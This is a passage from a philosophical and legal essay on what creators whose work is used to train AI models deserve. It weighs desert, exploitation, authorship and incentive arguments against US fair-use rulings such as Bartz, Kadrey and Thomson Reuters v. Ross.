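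Nozick replied that what makes someone deserve a reward needn't itself be deserved "all the way down". A runner didn't earn her long legs, but she still deserves the medal more than a rival who took a shortcut. Otherwise no one could deserve anything, and we couldn't say that underpaid nurses deserve more. Becker also can't give up the idea that people sometimes deserve rewards for their achievements.

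Scholars disagree about how much of the idea of desert Rawls meant to reject. On Samuel Scheffler's reading, Rawls allows that people deserve whatever just rules would give them, but denies that we can use desert to work out what those rules should be. On that view, creators would have to show that a rule paying them is just before they could say they deserve the money. Developers would be in the same position, since engineers didn't deserve their talents either.

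A more damaging objection in the case of training is that nobody can find out how much effort went into each of billions of web pages, or how much of a page's quality came from talent or luck. Some defenders of desert reply that people should use it only in small settings, such as a workplace, where they know who did what. That might work for annotators but not for everyone who has ever posted online, so a general payment scheme could reward effort only crudely.

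### Reaping without sowing

Many creators object less to going unrewarded for their effort than to developers profiting from it. The US Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in 1918, after the International News Service copied First World War reports from its rival, the Associated Press, and sold them to its own newspapers. The Court ruled against the International News Service for trying to "reap where it has not sown". Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that knowledge becomes "free as the air to common use" once its discoverer has shared it.

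Munzer gives the best argument for the majority's intuition. Suppose people who could work but choose not to were generally entitled to the benefits of other people's work. They could then tell a worker that they would take whatever she made unless she did something for them, which looks rather like extortion. So nobody has a general entitlement to benefit from another person's efforts. But Munzer points out that children and people who can't work have special entitlements, and that it is often fine to benefit from what others do. His argument shows that a developer has no general entitlement to a novelist's work, but not that everyone who benefits from another person's work owes them something.

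In her 1992 article *On Owning Information*, the legal scholar Wendy Gordon tried to say when work deserves a reward. She started from restitution, the part of the law that makes people give up gains they can't justly keep. For example, an account holder has to return money that a bank deposits by mistake. But the law usually gives nothing to people who provide benefits nobody requested. Someone who washes a stranger's car can't bill him, because the stranger may not have wanted it washed and can't return the benefit. Copiers, however, choose the benefit and could have left it alone.

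Gordon nevertheless rejected a general duty to pay. "A culture could not exist if all free riding were prohibited within it," she wrote. She wanted liability only in narrower cases, chiefly where the copier competes for the maker's own customers and where a legal right would repair a broken market. In such a market, the maker can't charge because anyone can copy her work, but buyers and sellers could agree on a price fairly easily if she had the right.

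News publishers come closest to meeting Gordon's conditions. A chatbot that summarizes the morning's reports competes for their readers, and publishers have already sold licenses to AI companies, so bargaining is possible. A novelist also has a reasonable case if people read generated fiction instead of hers. Someone who posts casually online has no customers to lose, and finding her to negotiate over a comment would cost more than the comment is worth. Gordon's account therefore supports payment claims for some professional creators but not for everyone whose work went into a model.

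### Taking unfair advantage

Creators often go further and call training exploitation. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) describes generative AI firms as extractive institutions, whose benefits go disproportionately to a few people. The paper mentions an open letter in which artists accused OpenAI of using them as "free bug testers, PR puppets".

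Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) offers a more exact test. He held that one party exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when both agree and both gain. A driver stuck in a blizzard may agree to pay $2,000 for a tow that normally costs $100. He is better off than if nobody had come, but the truck's owner has still exploited him. Comparing their gains wouldn't show this, because the tow may have saved the driver's life, a larger gain than the owner's. Wertheimer instead compared the price with the one that informed people under no special pressure would reach in a competitive market.

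By Wertheimer's test, the concentration of AI profits doesn't prove exploitation. Developers exploit creators if they take for nothing what they would otherwise have had to pay for, and licensing deals suggest that some works have a price. The price for training on a single novel might be low, since thousands of others would work nearly as well. Novelists could get more by bargaining together, but the higher price would come from their combined power and not from the competitive market that Wertheimer used as his standard. His account supports creators' claim to be paid but gives little support to a claim to a share of the profits.

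### When someone has already paid

Readers may have paid the novelist long before a developer copied her book. One could argue that she has already had her reward, since the later training required no more work from her. This is persuasive for a bestselling author, but less so for a novelist who earned very little from three years' work, because much of her effort is still unrewarded.

Readers also paid for their own benefit, not the developer's. If two guests enjoy a dinner and one brings the host a present, the other still ought to do something for the host. Becker's rule of equal sacrifice likewise concerns each beneficiary's part of the good, but he leaves open whether a painter should receive royalties when a buyer resells her canvas. The most natural extension of his rule is that someone who puts a work to a new use should contribute to the creator's reward, but the creator deserves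 no more in total, because she did no additional work.

Employees have a weaker claim against the company that paid them. If a newspaper paid a reporter a fair salary to write articles, their exchange is complete. If the newspaper later licenses its archive to an AI developer, she may reasonably ask for part of the money, but the new deal doesn't by itself show that she deserves it. Hollywood writers are paid again when networks rerun their shows, but they are entitled to that money because their union bargained for it, whether or not they deserve it.

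### Whether developers deserve their gains

Developers make something many people find useful, and their engineers work hard. By Becker's test, they deserve a reward for this if the work was permissible and left the public better off overall. Pirating books wasn't permissible, so it can't add to what they deserve. Becker also thinks that people who impose burdens on the public deserve burdens in return. Hazra and colleagues cite research that found a 21% fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release, and a 17% fall in posts for creating images after image generators appeared. These declines have to be weighed against the benefit of cheaper services to customers, so the figures alone don't show whether the public lost overall.

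Becker separates creative work from work that only passes something along. A medieval copyist's labor was useful, but the text didn't originate with him. AI engineers do more than copy, since they design the training process and choose the data. But they didn't originate the facts and turns of phrase the model learned, so they can't claim to deserve the value of those.

Investors risked their money, and risk counts toward desert on Hettinger's measure. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone's effort or risk was large enough to deserve many billions of dollars. A developer could answer that it is entitled to the money because customers freely chose to pay. Nozick would accept that kind of argument, since on his theory, whether holdings are just depends on how people acquired them, not on what they deserve. But that argument requires the developer to have a rightful claim to what it sells.

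### What the four creators deserve

The casual poster deserves very little for her comments. She made almost no effort and wasn't trying to produce anything of lasting use, so she resembles the man who knocked out the prisoner by accident. If a developer trained on photos of her children, she may deserve an apology or compensation.

The novelist deserves some payment from the developer, especially if her book earned little. She also deserves separate compensation for the piracy. Neither gives her a veto claim, because someone can deserve a reward for work without deserving the power to stop others from using it. Her effort doesn't justify a share claim either, since the model's earnings depend mostly on things she didn't do.

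The encyclopedia volunteer arguably deserves more than the novelist. He worked for nothing, and he meant to spread knowledge, which is roughly what the model does with his articles. His open license shows that he didn't ask for money, but people who ask for nothing can still deserve thanks. Becker's idea of a fitting return helps explain the volunteer's strong claim to credit, because seeing his name, or knowing that the developer had helped pay for the encyclopedia's servers, might please him more than a check.

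Munzer's worry about intentions doesn't apply to the annotator, who intended to improve the model. His contract entitles him to a wage, but that wage may be less than he deserves. Munzer would consider how difficult and unpleasant the work was. An annotator who spends months labeling descriptions of violence, so that a model learns to avoid them, deserves more than one who compares recipes.

But a company's later success doesn't by itself show that his wage was unfair. If the model had failed, he would have kept his pay and the investors would have lost their money. If he earned a decent wage for the hours and conditions, the exchange is complete under Becker's principle. If he earned too little, his employer owes him the difference, and possibly so does the developer that hired his employer and kept the price down.

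It is also harder to say whether anyone exploited the annotator. On Wertheimer's test, his employer exploited him if it hid what the work involved or used his desperation to pay him less than the competitive rate. Some philosophers, including Ruth Sample, think that an employer can exploit people by taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, even if it pays the going rate. An annotator who accepted low pay because his country offered nothing better would have a complaint on her view but not on Wertheimer's. Neither view automatically entitles him to part of the model. Munzer, however, thinks that the idea of deserving a reward for labor chiefly supports protecting workers' interests inside companies. That would give the annotator a better argument than the other three for a voice in the company he worked for.

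## Authorship, personality and permission

Many writers and artists still feel personally attached to their work after they sell it. Goetze quotes the artist Karla Ortiz, who said of the pictures that AI companies had trained on, "that's my life. It feels like my identity." If a work is part of its maker in this sense, someone who uses it without permission wrongs her personally, even if she loses no money. That would explain why a creator might refuse permission at any price, and why she might care more about credit than payment. Labor and desert explain both poorly.

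Uszkai (2017) points out in *Intellectual Property Has No Personality* that English-speaking scholars have mostly justified intellectual property by appealing to labor or usefulness. Justifications based on the creator's personality come mainly from German philosophy and from French and German law.

### A book as a speech

Printers in eighteenth-century Germany often reprinted successful books without permission. The philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose own books were among those reprinted, attacked the practice in a 1785 essay known in an early translation as *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*. He didn't accuse the reprinters of taking the author's property. He said that an author keeps whatever property he has in his thoughts after someone reprints them, and that people who buy a book haven't agreed to any limit on what they do with it. Kant therefore accepted the point that causes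 trouble for the story of the stolen grain, and looked for another reason why reprinting was wrong.

Kant thought that a book is a speech. The author speaks to the public, and the publisher only delivers the words, like a messenger. His argument has four steps:

1. Whoever publishes a book speaks to the public in the author's name.
2. Nobody may conduct another person's business in that person's name against his will. Someone who does so must hand over the profits and make good any loss.
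3. An unauthorized reprinter conducts the author's business against the author's will.
4. The reprinter therefore owes the profits and the damages.

Owning a copy doesn't give the reprinter the right to publish it. The owner may burn it in front of the author, but publishing it makes the author answerable for the words, and owning something never gives anyone the power to make commitments on another person's behalf. Similarly, someone who buys a politician's old letterhead at an auction can't use it to send letters in her name.

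Kant's argument protects less than creators might like. He thought the reprinter owed damages to the authorized publisher, because the author had handed that business over to the publisher. In his view, someone who substantially reworked a book and published it under his own name did nothing wrong, and neither did a translator, since readers were getting a different speech. Kant thought anyone could copy drawings and sculptures and sell the copies, because he saw them as things that exist on their own, not as acts of speaking.

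Few lawyers adopted Kant's theory, according to Kawohl's *Commentary on Kant's essay "On the Injustice of Reprinting Books" (1785)*. Kant belonged to a class of professors and officials who considered money an unworthy reason to write, while the professional writers of the next generation wanted property they could sell. Kawohl suggests that the theory may be more useful now, in disputes about online communication. It at least describes a wrong that can occur even if the victim loses nothing.

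### Whether training speaks for anyone

Philosophers who defend image generators have used Kant's principle against the artists. They argue that a program in training processes pictures without showing them to an audience or presenting them in the artist's name, so it can't usurp her speech. A picture that a user later generates isn't the artist's work, any more than it would be if a human admirer had painted it. Imitating a style becomes impersonation only when someone leads others to believe that the artist made the picture, and that depends on the user. If imitation were wrong in itself, human artists would constantly be doing wrong.

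Kant would probably have agreed about the pictures, since he allowed people to sell outright copies of them. The argument is less secure for books, because it assumes that a model contains no copies of its training data. Llama 3.1 70B does contain a copy of *Harry Potter*, though few authors are in Rowling's position. A company whose chatbot recited the novel chapter by chapter would be delivering her speech to the public without her authority, just as the reprinters did.

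Kant's principle applies even more directly when a chatbot attributes to a journalist a sentence she never wrote. The old reprinters at least published what the author had said, whereas here the public holds her answerable for words that aren't hers. But her complaint has little to do with training, because a chatbot could invent a quotation from someone whose work it had never processed. Her complaint concerns her reputation, so a developer could owe her a correction without owing her anything as a data creator.

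Books3 also involves the kind of wrong Kant described, but the person who put the collection on file-sharing networks committed it. The developers who downloaded the books were more like customers of a pirate printer. They aren't innocent if they knew where the books came from, but they didn't speak for the authors.

So I would not expect Kant's essay to justify a veto over training.

But speaking for a person is not the only way to wrong her, and the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel offered a broader account of what ties people to the things they make.

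### Property as part of a person

Hegel held that a person's will can be fully free only if it takes effect in the world, and that property lets it do so. Hughes explains that, for Hegel, an owner puts her will into a thing by seizing, shaping or marking it, and that respecting her claim is one way other people recognize her as a person. Labor can form this tie, but it isn't necessary. Hughes keeps a rock from the coast of Corsica that he did no work on, because it reminds him of days he spent there.

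This theory suits some works much better than others. Hughes finds plenty of personality in novels, paintings and songs, but little in a road map of Ohio, because the mapmaker has to put the roads where they are. Programmers and engineers also work under tight constraints, although two programmers may solve a problem in recognizably different ways. Much of what AI developers collect, such as product descriptions and reference pages, leaves as little room for personality as the road map does.

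In *Property and Personhood* (1982), the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin drew a similar line between kinds of property. Insurance money makes up for a wedding ring stolen from a jeweler, but no replacement will do for one stolen from a loving wearer. Radin called the jeweler's ring fungible property and the wearer's ring personal property, and thought personal property has a stronger claim to protection. She didn't think strong feelings were enough, since people can be attached to things in unhealthy ways. She would deny the stronger protection where there is a moral consensus that attachment to that kind of thing is incompatible with a healthy life. There is no such consensus against a novelist's attachment to her book.

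Radin measured a person's attachment to an object by the pain of losing it, but a novelist still has her novel after an AI is trained on it. She may, however, lose control over how other people encounter it. Hughes thinks an author can sell copies without giving up part of herself as long as the public knows that the work is hers and nobody changes it without her approval.

He also found a puzzle in the theory. If a creator's rights rest on her personal tie to a work, selling all her rights suggests that the tie is gone, and it is unclear why she should get to choose the buyer. Yet an artist who has given up an image may still object when a fringe political group adopts it as a symbol. The tie seems to outlast the sale, and many legal systems treat it as lasting.

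### Moral rights in law

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has protected two personal rights since 1928. The right of attribution lets an author claim a work as hers. The right of integrity lets her object to distortions and other derogatory treatment of the work that would harm her honor or reputation. She keeps both rights after selling the copyright.

In France, an author's moral rights last forever, and she can't sign them away. She also decides when a work is ready for the public. German law combines an author's personal and financial interests in a single right, which she can license but can't transfer during her lifetime, and which ends seventy years after her death. The United States gives a right of attribution only to the makers of certain original artworks.

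The makers of the 1948 Hollywood film *The Iron Curtain* used music by Dmitri Shostakovich and other Soviet composers in a story about Soviet spies. The composers objected to their music being used to support the film's message, although nobody had altered the music or hidden who wrote it. The music was free to use in the United States, and a New York court rejected their complaint, but a French court later accepted that the film had done them moral damage.

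A training dataset rarely breaches a creator's right of attribution or integrity, because it holds private copies that nobody presents to the public. Whether a model's weights breach these rights is a harder question, but most of what a model generates isn't any particular author's work. To rely on either right, a creator usually has to point to an output that people can connect with her.

### Borrowed names and unwanted company

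Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, users found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to a request produced impressive fantasy scenes. Rutkowski objected publicly, and the company behind Stable Diffusion eventually disabled the feature for his work. Goetze reports that Rutkowski and other artists noticed less interest in commissioning them once generators could imitate their work.

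Rutkowski's complaint about his name is stronger than his complaint about his style. Many painters share features of a style, and each learned some of them from others. But his name refers only to him, and users were typing it to get images that could pass as his. Hughes thinks the personality theory fits nothing better than a person's public image, because that image doesn't depend on a book or painting. Stopping image generators from responding to living artists' names would protect the link between artists and their public image without giving anyone control over a way of painting.

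Hegel's remarks on copying also support Rutkowski to some extent. He thought that an artist who copied a picture by hand did not infringe, because the copy displayed the copyist's skill. Hughes notes that Hegel probably didn't consider machines that could imitate art in quantity. Someone who types an artist's name into an image generator shows very little skill, so Hegel's reason for excusing the copyist doesn't apply.

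The American cartoonist Sarah Andersen has had a worse experience. Far-right trolls edited her comics to carry racist messages, and she had to tell angry readers that she hadn't made the edits. She later learned that image generators could imitate parts of her style. The trolls didn't use AI, but a generator that imitated her well would let them make new comics instead of altering old ones. Both moral rights protect her here, because readers would blame her for a message she rejects. Westkamp (2026), in *AI ethics and creators’ feelings*, wants to give human artists a dedicated right to object. He argues that fully automated output shouldn't generally benefit from copyright's exception for pastiche, which permits some imitation of other people's work.

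This is harder to extend to every purpose a model might serve. A novelist who hates a political party may be upset that its staff draft speeches with a chatbot trained partly on her book. But nobody will associate those speeches with her, and her book made no detectable difference to them. A retired English teacher whose former pupils write the same speeches has a closer connection to them, but we wouldn't give her a veto.

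### Publishing for people

Goetze argues that developers need permission to train on people's work even if no one could recognize that work in a model's output. His reason is that people share their work with expectations about how it will be used. An illustrator who posts a drawing knows that other artists will study it, and she usually welcomes that. Until recently, most artists didn't know that companies were collecting their drawings to train models. They never developed a custom of allowing it, so a developer has to ask.

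Goetze compares this with social media. People told their friends about their lives on Facebook, and the company used the information to target advertisements. Agreeing to be open with friends didn't mean agreeing to anything else. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Kai Spiekermann and his colleagues, who point out that secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even if some good comes of it. Goetze thinks the wrong is using people merely as a means, which Kant's moral philosophy forbids.

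Goetze's argument avoids a difficulty that defeated the labor theory. A student who imitates an illustrator stays within the custom, so the illustrator can object to the developer without objecting to the student. The argument also doesn't depend on whether the weights contain any of her expression, because it concerns what the developer did with her drawing.

One weakness is that there can be no custom allowing training without there being one that forbids it. Search engines also copied web pages in bulk without asking, and most site owners put up with it, partly because the engines sent them visitors. People may judge a new use by what they get back from it as much as by what they expected when they posted.

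Expectations also change, and someone who posts a drawing today probably knows that a company may train on it. But knowing this isn't agreeing to it, just as a tourist who has read a sign about pickpockets hasn't agreed to lose his wallet. If knowing were enough, developers could have made training permissible by doing it until everyone was used to it. Goetze's argument therefore has to rest on the uses creators accept, not the ones they can predict. Interviews and surveys provide direct evidence of what creators accept.

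### What creators say they want

The Authors Guild, a professional organization for writers, surveyed 2,400 of its members at the end of 2023 and found that almost all opposed training without permission. *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) cites that survey but reports more varied views from its own interviews with 33 writers in the United States and Canada. The researchers sought out novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers, some of whom regularly used AI.

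Whenever these writers mentioned an audience or reader, they meant a human one. They expected other writers to learn from them and even imitate them, which one novelist called being "a link in the creative chain". Many felt that AI training was different. A romance novelist compared it to foreign rights, which a publisher has to negotiate separately. An essayist who had written throughout a gender transition trusted readers to notice when each piece was written, but feared that a model would strip away the dates and that people might use the result against trans people.

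Others were ambivalent or even pleased, often because they thought information should be free. One novelist who had never used a chatbot thought that influencing how the machine thinks might secure a bigger place in history than an encyclopedia entry. Some writers from racial groups that are poorly represented in books wanted models to include their work. Several said they would gladly contribute to a model that helped people learn to read, but doubted that anyone could hold a company to that purpose. Professional writers usually expected money but knew that any individual payment might be tiny. One journalist admitted, "I don't actually want a check for 23 cents."

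*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* covered a different group of seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. Almost all of the 20 wanted developers to ask before using their work, and all of them wanted payment. Only some wanted credit. Of those who didn't, some thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter, some thought the credit belonged to their employer, and others didn't want their names connected with whatever users might generate. That last reason fits Kant's view that putting an author's name on words makes the author answer for them.

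Several employees thought a company could train on work it had paid for, but they felt differently about personal projects. One engineer said staff couldn't really refuse. A programmer was comfortable with training only because the tools were still weak, and said he would be more reluctant if they threatened his job. Models have improved a great deal since then, so people who agreed at the time may not agree now.

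Neither group of interviewees was a random sample, and people can want things that nobody owes them. Still, Goetze's argument depends on what creators accept, and most of these creators didn't accept silent collection. Few wanted to forbid training altogether. They wanted to know who was asking and what the model was for, and to have a real chance to say no. Asking billions of people would be slow and expensive. An opt-out would be cheaper, but it would treat everyone who never heard of it as having agreed.

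### What authorship gives the four creators

The novelist has a good claim that the developer should have asked her permission. Authors sell translation and film rights separately, so putting a book on sale doesn't permit every use of it, and the developer didn't even buy a copy. She can also object if a chatbot reproduces her chapters or attributes invented quotations to her. None of this makes her a part-owner of the model or entitles her to stop it from writing in her genre.

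The volunteer gave permission in advance by choosing an open license. His encyclopedia articles are also closer to the road map than the novel, because he wrote them in a neutral voice and strangers rewrote them. The personality theory therefore adds little to his claim to credit, which rests on the condition in his license.

The casual poster has a much stronger claim here than she did under labor or desert. Radin listed family albums and photographs among things people treat as part of themselves, and the poster shared her pictures so that friends could see her children. She has a veto over training on them, and clicking through terms she never read is poor evidence that she gave it up. Her comments under strangers' videos are less personal, so her complaint about those is weaker.

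The annotator already gave the permission that the others want to be asked for. He knew that his judgments would train a model, and he made them under instructions that probably left little room for his personality. He would have a complaint if his employer had misled him about the purpose, for example by telling him that his ratings would improve a tutor for schoolchildren when they were going into a system for choosing military targets.

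## Copyright as an incentive to create

Many defenders of copyright, especially in the United States, think creators have a right to their works only once the law gives them one. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights for a limited time in order "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". On this view, copyright is a way to get more good books and pictures made, so creators should have a claim over AI training if and only if giving them one would leave the public better off. Their effort and their attachment to a work matter only if they affect what people go on to make.

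### What copyright costs readers

Suppose a novelist needs $30,000 to make writing her next book worth her time. Four thousand readers would pay up to $15 for it, and another six thousand would pay up to $5. An extra electronic copy costs nothing to make.

If anyone could copy the book, its price would fall to zero and all ten thousand people could read it. The 4,000 who value it at $15 and the 6,000 who value it at $5 would get $90,000 worth of reading in total. But the novelist would earn nothing, so she wouldn't write it. With copyright, she can charge $15 and earn $60,000, more than the $50,000 she would earn at $5, so she writes the book. Six thousand people then go without it and lose $30,000 worth of reading, even though their copies would have cost nothing to make. That loss is worth accepting only because there would otherwise be no book.

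In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) describe copyright as a trade-off between incentives and access, and cite US court decisions that apply this idea from as early as 1834. They point out that copyright also raises costs for people who want to build on existing works, as AI developers say they do.

Once a novel exists, charging for it still keeps some readers away, but payment can no longer affect whether it gets written. In 1998 Congress added twenty years to US copyrights, including those on existing works. Seventeen economists, among them Milton Friedman, told the Supreme Court that the extension gave almost no incentive to create new works and none for works that already existed, but the Court upheld it.

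The same reasoning counts against most claims over existing training data. Novelists who published in 2015 weren't relying on fees from AI developers, so paying them now can't affect whether those books were written. Piracy is different because authors would expect to earn little from their next book if people could freely download stolen copies. The incentive view therefore supports penalties for companies that use pirate libraries, whatever they do with the books.

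One objection is that if a government kept withdrawing the reward it offers authors as soon as they finished their work, authors would soon stop believing the offer. That is a good reason to honor existing copyrights, but it doesn't show that those copyrights cover AI training. American courts are now deciding roughly that question.

### Paying for the next book

The incentive argument is stronger for future works. Suppose AI-generated novels draw away 60% of the readers in each group. The novelist can still sell 1,600 copies at $15, but the $24,000 this brings in is less than the $30,000 the book would cost her to write, so she gives it up. The readers who still prefer her work would have valued the book at $36,000, so the public would gain if AI developers, or anyone else, paid her the missing $6,000.

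The payment depends on how much she needs to keep writing, not on how much the model learned from her or how much the developer earns. If 70% of her readers switched to AI novels, the rest would value the book at only $27,000. She would then be owed nothing under the incentive view, because the public would be better off if she did something else. Someone who thinks novels have a value beyond what readers will pay for them has reason to reject this harsh conclusion.

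### Turning copyright into a patent

Some philosophers who defend image generators accept the incentive view and argue that a right over training would make copyright too much like a patent. An American author gets copyright automatically by writing down something original, while an inventor has to apply for a patent and show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Only about 56% of the US applications filed between 1996 and 2005 led to a patent. A patent gives much broader control, since nobody else may make, use or sell the invention, whereas copyright mainly forbids copying.

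An artist who wants to control training is asking to control how others use her pictures, even when the results look nothing like them. That would give her something close to a patent on every sketch she posted. If the rule applied to human artists too, it would be disastrous, because they constantly learn from each other's work. An illustrator would need licenses from everyone who influenced her, and would probably pay large studios much more than she collected.

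Artists could reply that the law should restrict only AI training. The same philosophers consider that arbitrary, because they see no reason for it except to protect one profession from a new technology. They also expect customers to gain more from cheap pictures than artists lose.

The charge of arbitrariness is a serious problem for a theory like Goetze's, which has to explain why developers wrong artists and students don't. It is a weaker objection to the incentive view, on which every copyright rule is a policy that lawmakers choose for its effects. Some of these rules are very narrow. In the United States, for example, anyone may record a cover of a released song without permission if they pay a rate that officials set. A special rule for AI training would be no stranger than that. It might not stretch copyright far, because developers copy whole works into their datasets. But lawmakers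 would still need evidence that the rule led people to make more or better work.

### Artists and weavers

The same philosophers think that the artists' strongest complaint is about losing their living, and that copyright isn't the right remedy for it. Power looms ruined hand-weavers without copying anyone's cloth. In their view, artists who lose customers to image generators are in the same position and are no more deserving than the weavers. If society should help people displaced by technology, it should help all of them.

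This is convincing as a point about fairness. But the incentive view is about benefit to the public, and the public may depend on creators in a way it never depended on weavers. A power loom keeps working after the last hand-weaver retires, while a chatbot that answers questions about a city council still depends on someone attending the meetings. If chatbots take so many readers from a newspaper that it closes, the public loses its reporting, which the chatbots also relied on.

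The incentive argument works better for reporters than for novelists. Developers generate much of their training data with other models, and a model that writes good stories may not need new novels to keep doing so. An illustrator making this argument would have to show that the public, and not only she, would lose something if she stopped working.

### Whether creators are earning less or making less

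There is good evidence that generative AI has reduced some creators' income. Part of it is the fall in online job posts described earlier. Hui, Reshef and Zhou also studied freelancers on the platform Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Compared with freelancers whose work the chatbot affected less, writers and others in exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. A strong record didn't protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost the most.

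Websites are also losing visitors. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-generated summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which people are less likely to investigate further anyway, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect. Dai and colleagues cite a 2026 field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which is less prone to this problem and also found that the summaries divert readers from the publishers whose pages they summarize.

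On the incentive view, lower income matters only if it leads people to make less work or worse work. The best evidence of that comes from volunteers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The quality of the remaining posts hardly changed, though it should have risen if only trivial questions had disappeared.

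Burtch and colleagues found a similar decline on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people go there partly for company. Neither site pays its contributors, so a licensing fee to the platform's owner might do little to bring back those who left.

Equally good evidence about novels or illustrations is harder to find. Many novelists earn very little from writing and continue anyway, so a fall in income could leave output almost unchanged. But most of these studies measured the effects of models far weaker than today's, so the present effects could be much larger.

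None of these studies isolates the effect of training without permission, and a chatbot trained only on licensed text would also compete with writers. A right over training would help writers only if it earned them enough to make up for that competition.

### Whether selling the right would work

Dai and colleagues built a mathematical model of a market in which an AI firm buys work from creators. They conclude that free use fails, since people have little reason to make things that a firm can take and replace. They also conclude that strong individual rights, which would let each creator sell permission to train on their work, fail even if making deals costs nothing.

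A buyer's market power can leave a creator with too little incentive even when she owns her work and sells it freely. As a simplified example, let *q* be the quality of her work, and suppose that each unit of quality is worth $10 to the public and that reaching quality *q* costs her *q*²/2 dollars. The best quality for the public is *q* = 10, because beyond that point another unit costs more than it is worth. If a single firm buys the work and pays her a price *p* per unit, she will choose *q* = *p*. The firm keeps (10 − *p*) on each unit, so its profit is (10 − *p*) × *p*, which is largest when *p* = 5. She then chooses *q* = 5, half the quality that is best for the public.

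In Dai and colleagues' fuller model, the most original creators do worst because the firm prefers typical data and cuts prices most sharply for unusual work. People also rely more on AI tools as the tools improve, so their work becomes more alike and models trained on it get worse. The researchers call this the "curse of precision".

Researchers have proposed having an intermediary bargain for all creators together and pay each one according to what their work adds. In their model this restores the right incentives, but they assume the intermediary knows everything relevant and faithfully serves the creators. The severity of the original problem also depends on how hard AI companies compete for data. A large newspaper with several bidders can demand far more than a novelist negotiating alone.

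Giving creators rights over training would also be expensive for other people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, told a court that at least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. Negotiating with the owner of every page would be practically impossible, and only the richest companies could afford to try. This is a strong argument against requiring permission for each work, but a weaker one against a levy on large developers' revenue, which a small company or a university wouldn't have to pay.

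### How American courts count the harm

American judges weigh costs and benefits like these when they decide whether a use is fair. The law gives them four factors to consider: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first usually depends on whether the use is transformative, meaning it adds something new. Concerns about incentives arise mainly under the fourth.

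In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative". The authors suing Anthropic feared that its models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also lead to more competing books, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from such competition.

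Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed in *Kadrey v. Meta*, although Meta won. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors who sued needed a decisive win on market harm. He rejected their arguments that Meta's model could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licensing fees. He thought plaintiffs could often succeed with a different argument, market dilution, which is that a model can generate so many competing works so quickly that people stop buying the originals. He doubted that this would hurt the sales of someone like Agatha Christie much, but thought it could prevent the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to keep writing.

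The dilution argument applies the incentive view directly to AI. It gives the most protection to unknown writers, reversing the awkward result of basing claims on memorization. But the writers who sued lost because they had given the court no useful evidence of dilution. Dai and colleagues note that the judge said the case could well have gone the other way with better evidence.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that dilution shouldn't count, because copyright protects only an author's expression. A new song that copies none of an old song's words or melody can take its listeners without infringing copyright. The group also notes that painters feared the camera, but portrait painting later revived and painters earned money by selling photographic reproductions of their work. People who make things with AI are creators too, and the US Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000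 works made with its help.

The last point matters because the incentive view should count those works as a benefit. The argument about expression is less persuasive outside a courtroom. If there are so many new songs that nobody can earn a living as a songwriter, the public has the same reason to worry whether or not the new songs copy old ones. It is more useful to ask whether people would miss the songs that went unwritten as a result.

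Both judges also refused to count lost licensing fees as harm. Every unpaid use involves an unpaid fee, so if that fee counted as harm, creators would win every case. The same circularity may undermine moral arguments that cite licensing deals as proof that training has a fair price, since some developers may have signed those deals only to avoid being sued.

### The ruling on Ross

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* led to the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross was a startup that built a search engine for lawyers, which answered questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 practice questions with good and bad answers, copying many of the questions from headnotes. Headnotes are short summaries of points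 of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database.

Ross's search engine never showed users a headnote, but the court ruled against Ross in September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, explained that Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with their owner. Some law firms had already switched from Westlaw to Ross. The incentive argument is unusually simple here, because few companies would pay editors to write headnotes if a rival could use them to build a replacement.

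The Third Circuit's Ross ruling may not reach far. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted that the judges explicitly said this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect to test their reasoning in cases that are. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes involve relatively little creativity and that Ross competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. In that last respect, a chatbot that summarizes the day's news looks much more like Ross than one that writes poems.

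### Cases that courts have yet to decide

The largest case combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, and OpenAI has quoted the US government's brief in its defense (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

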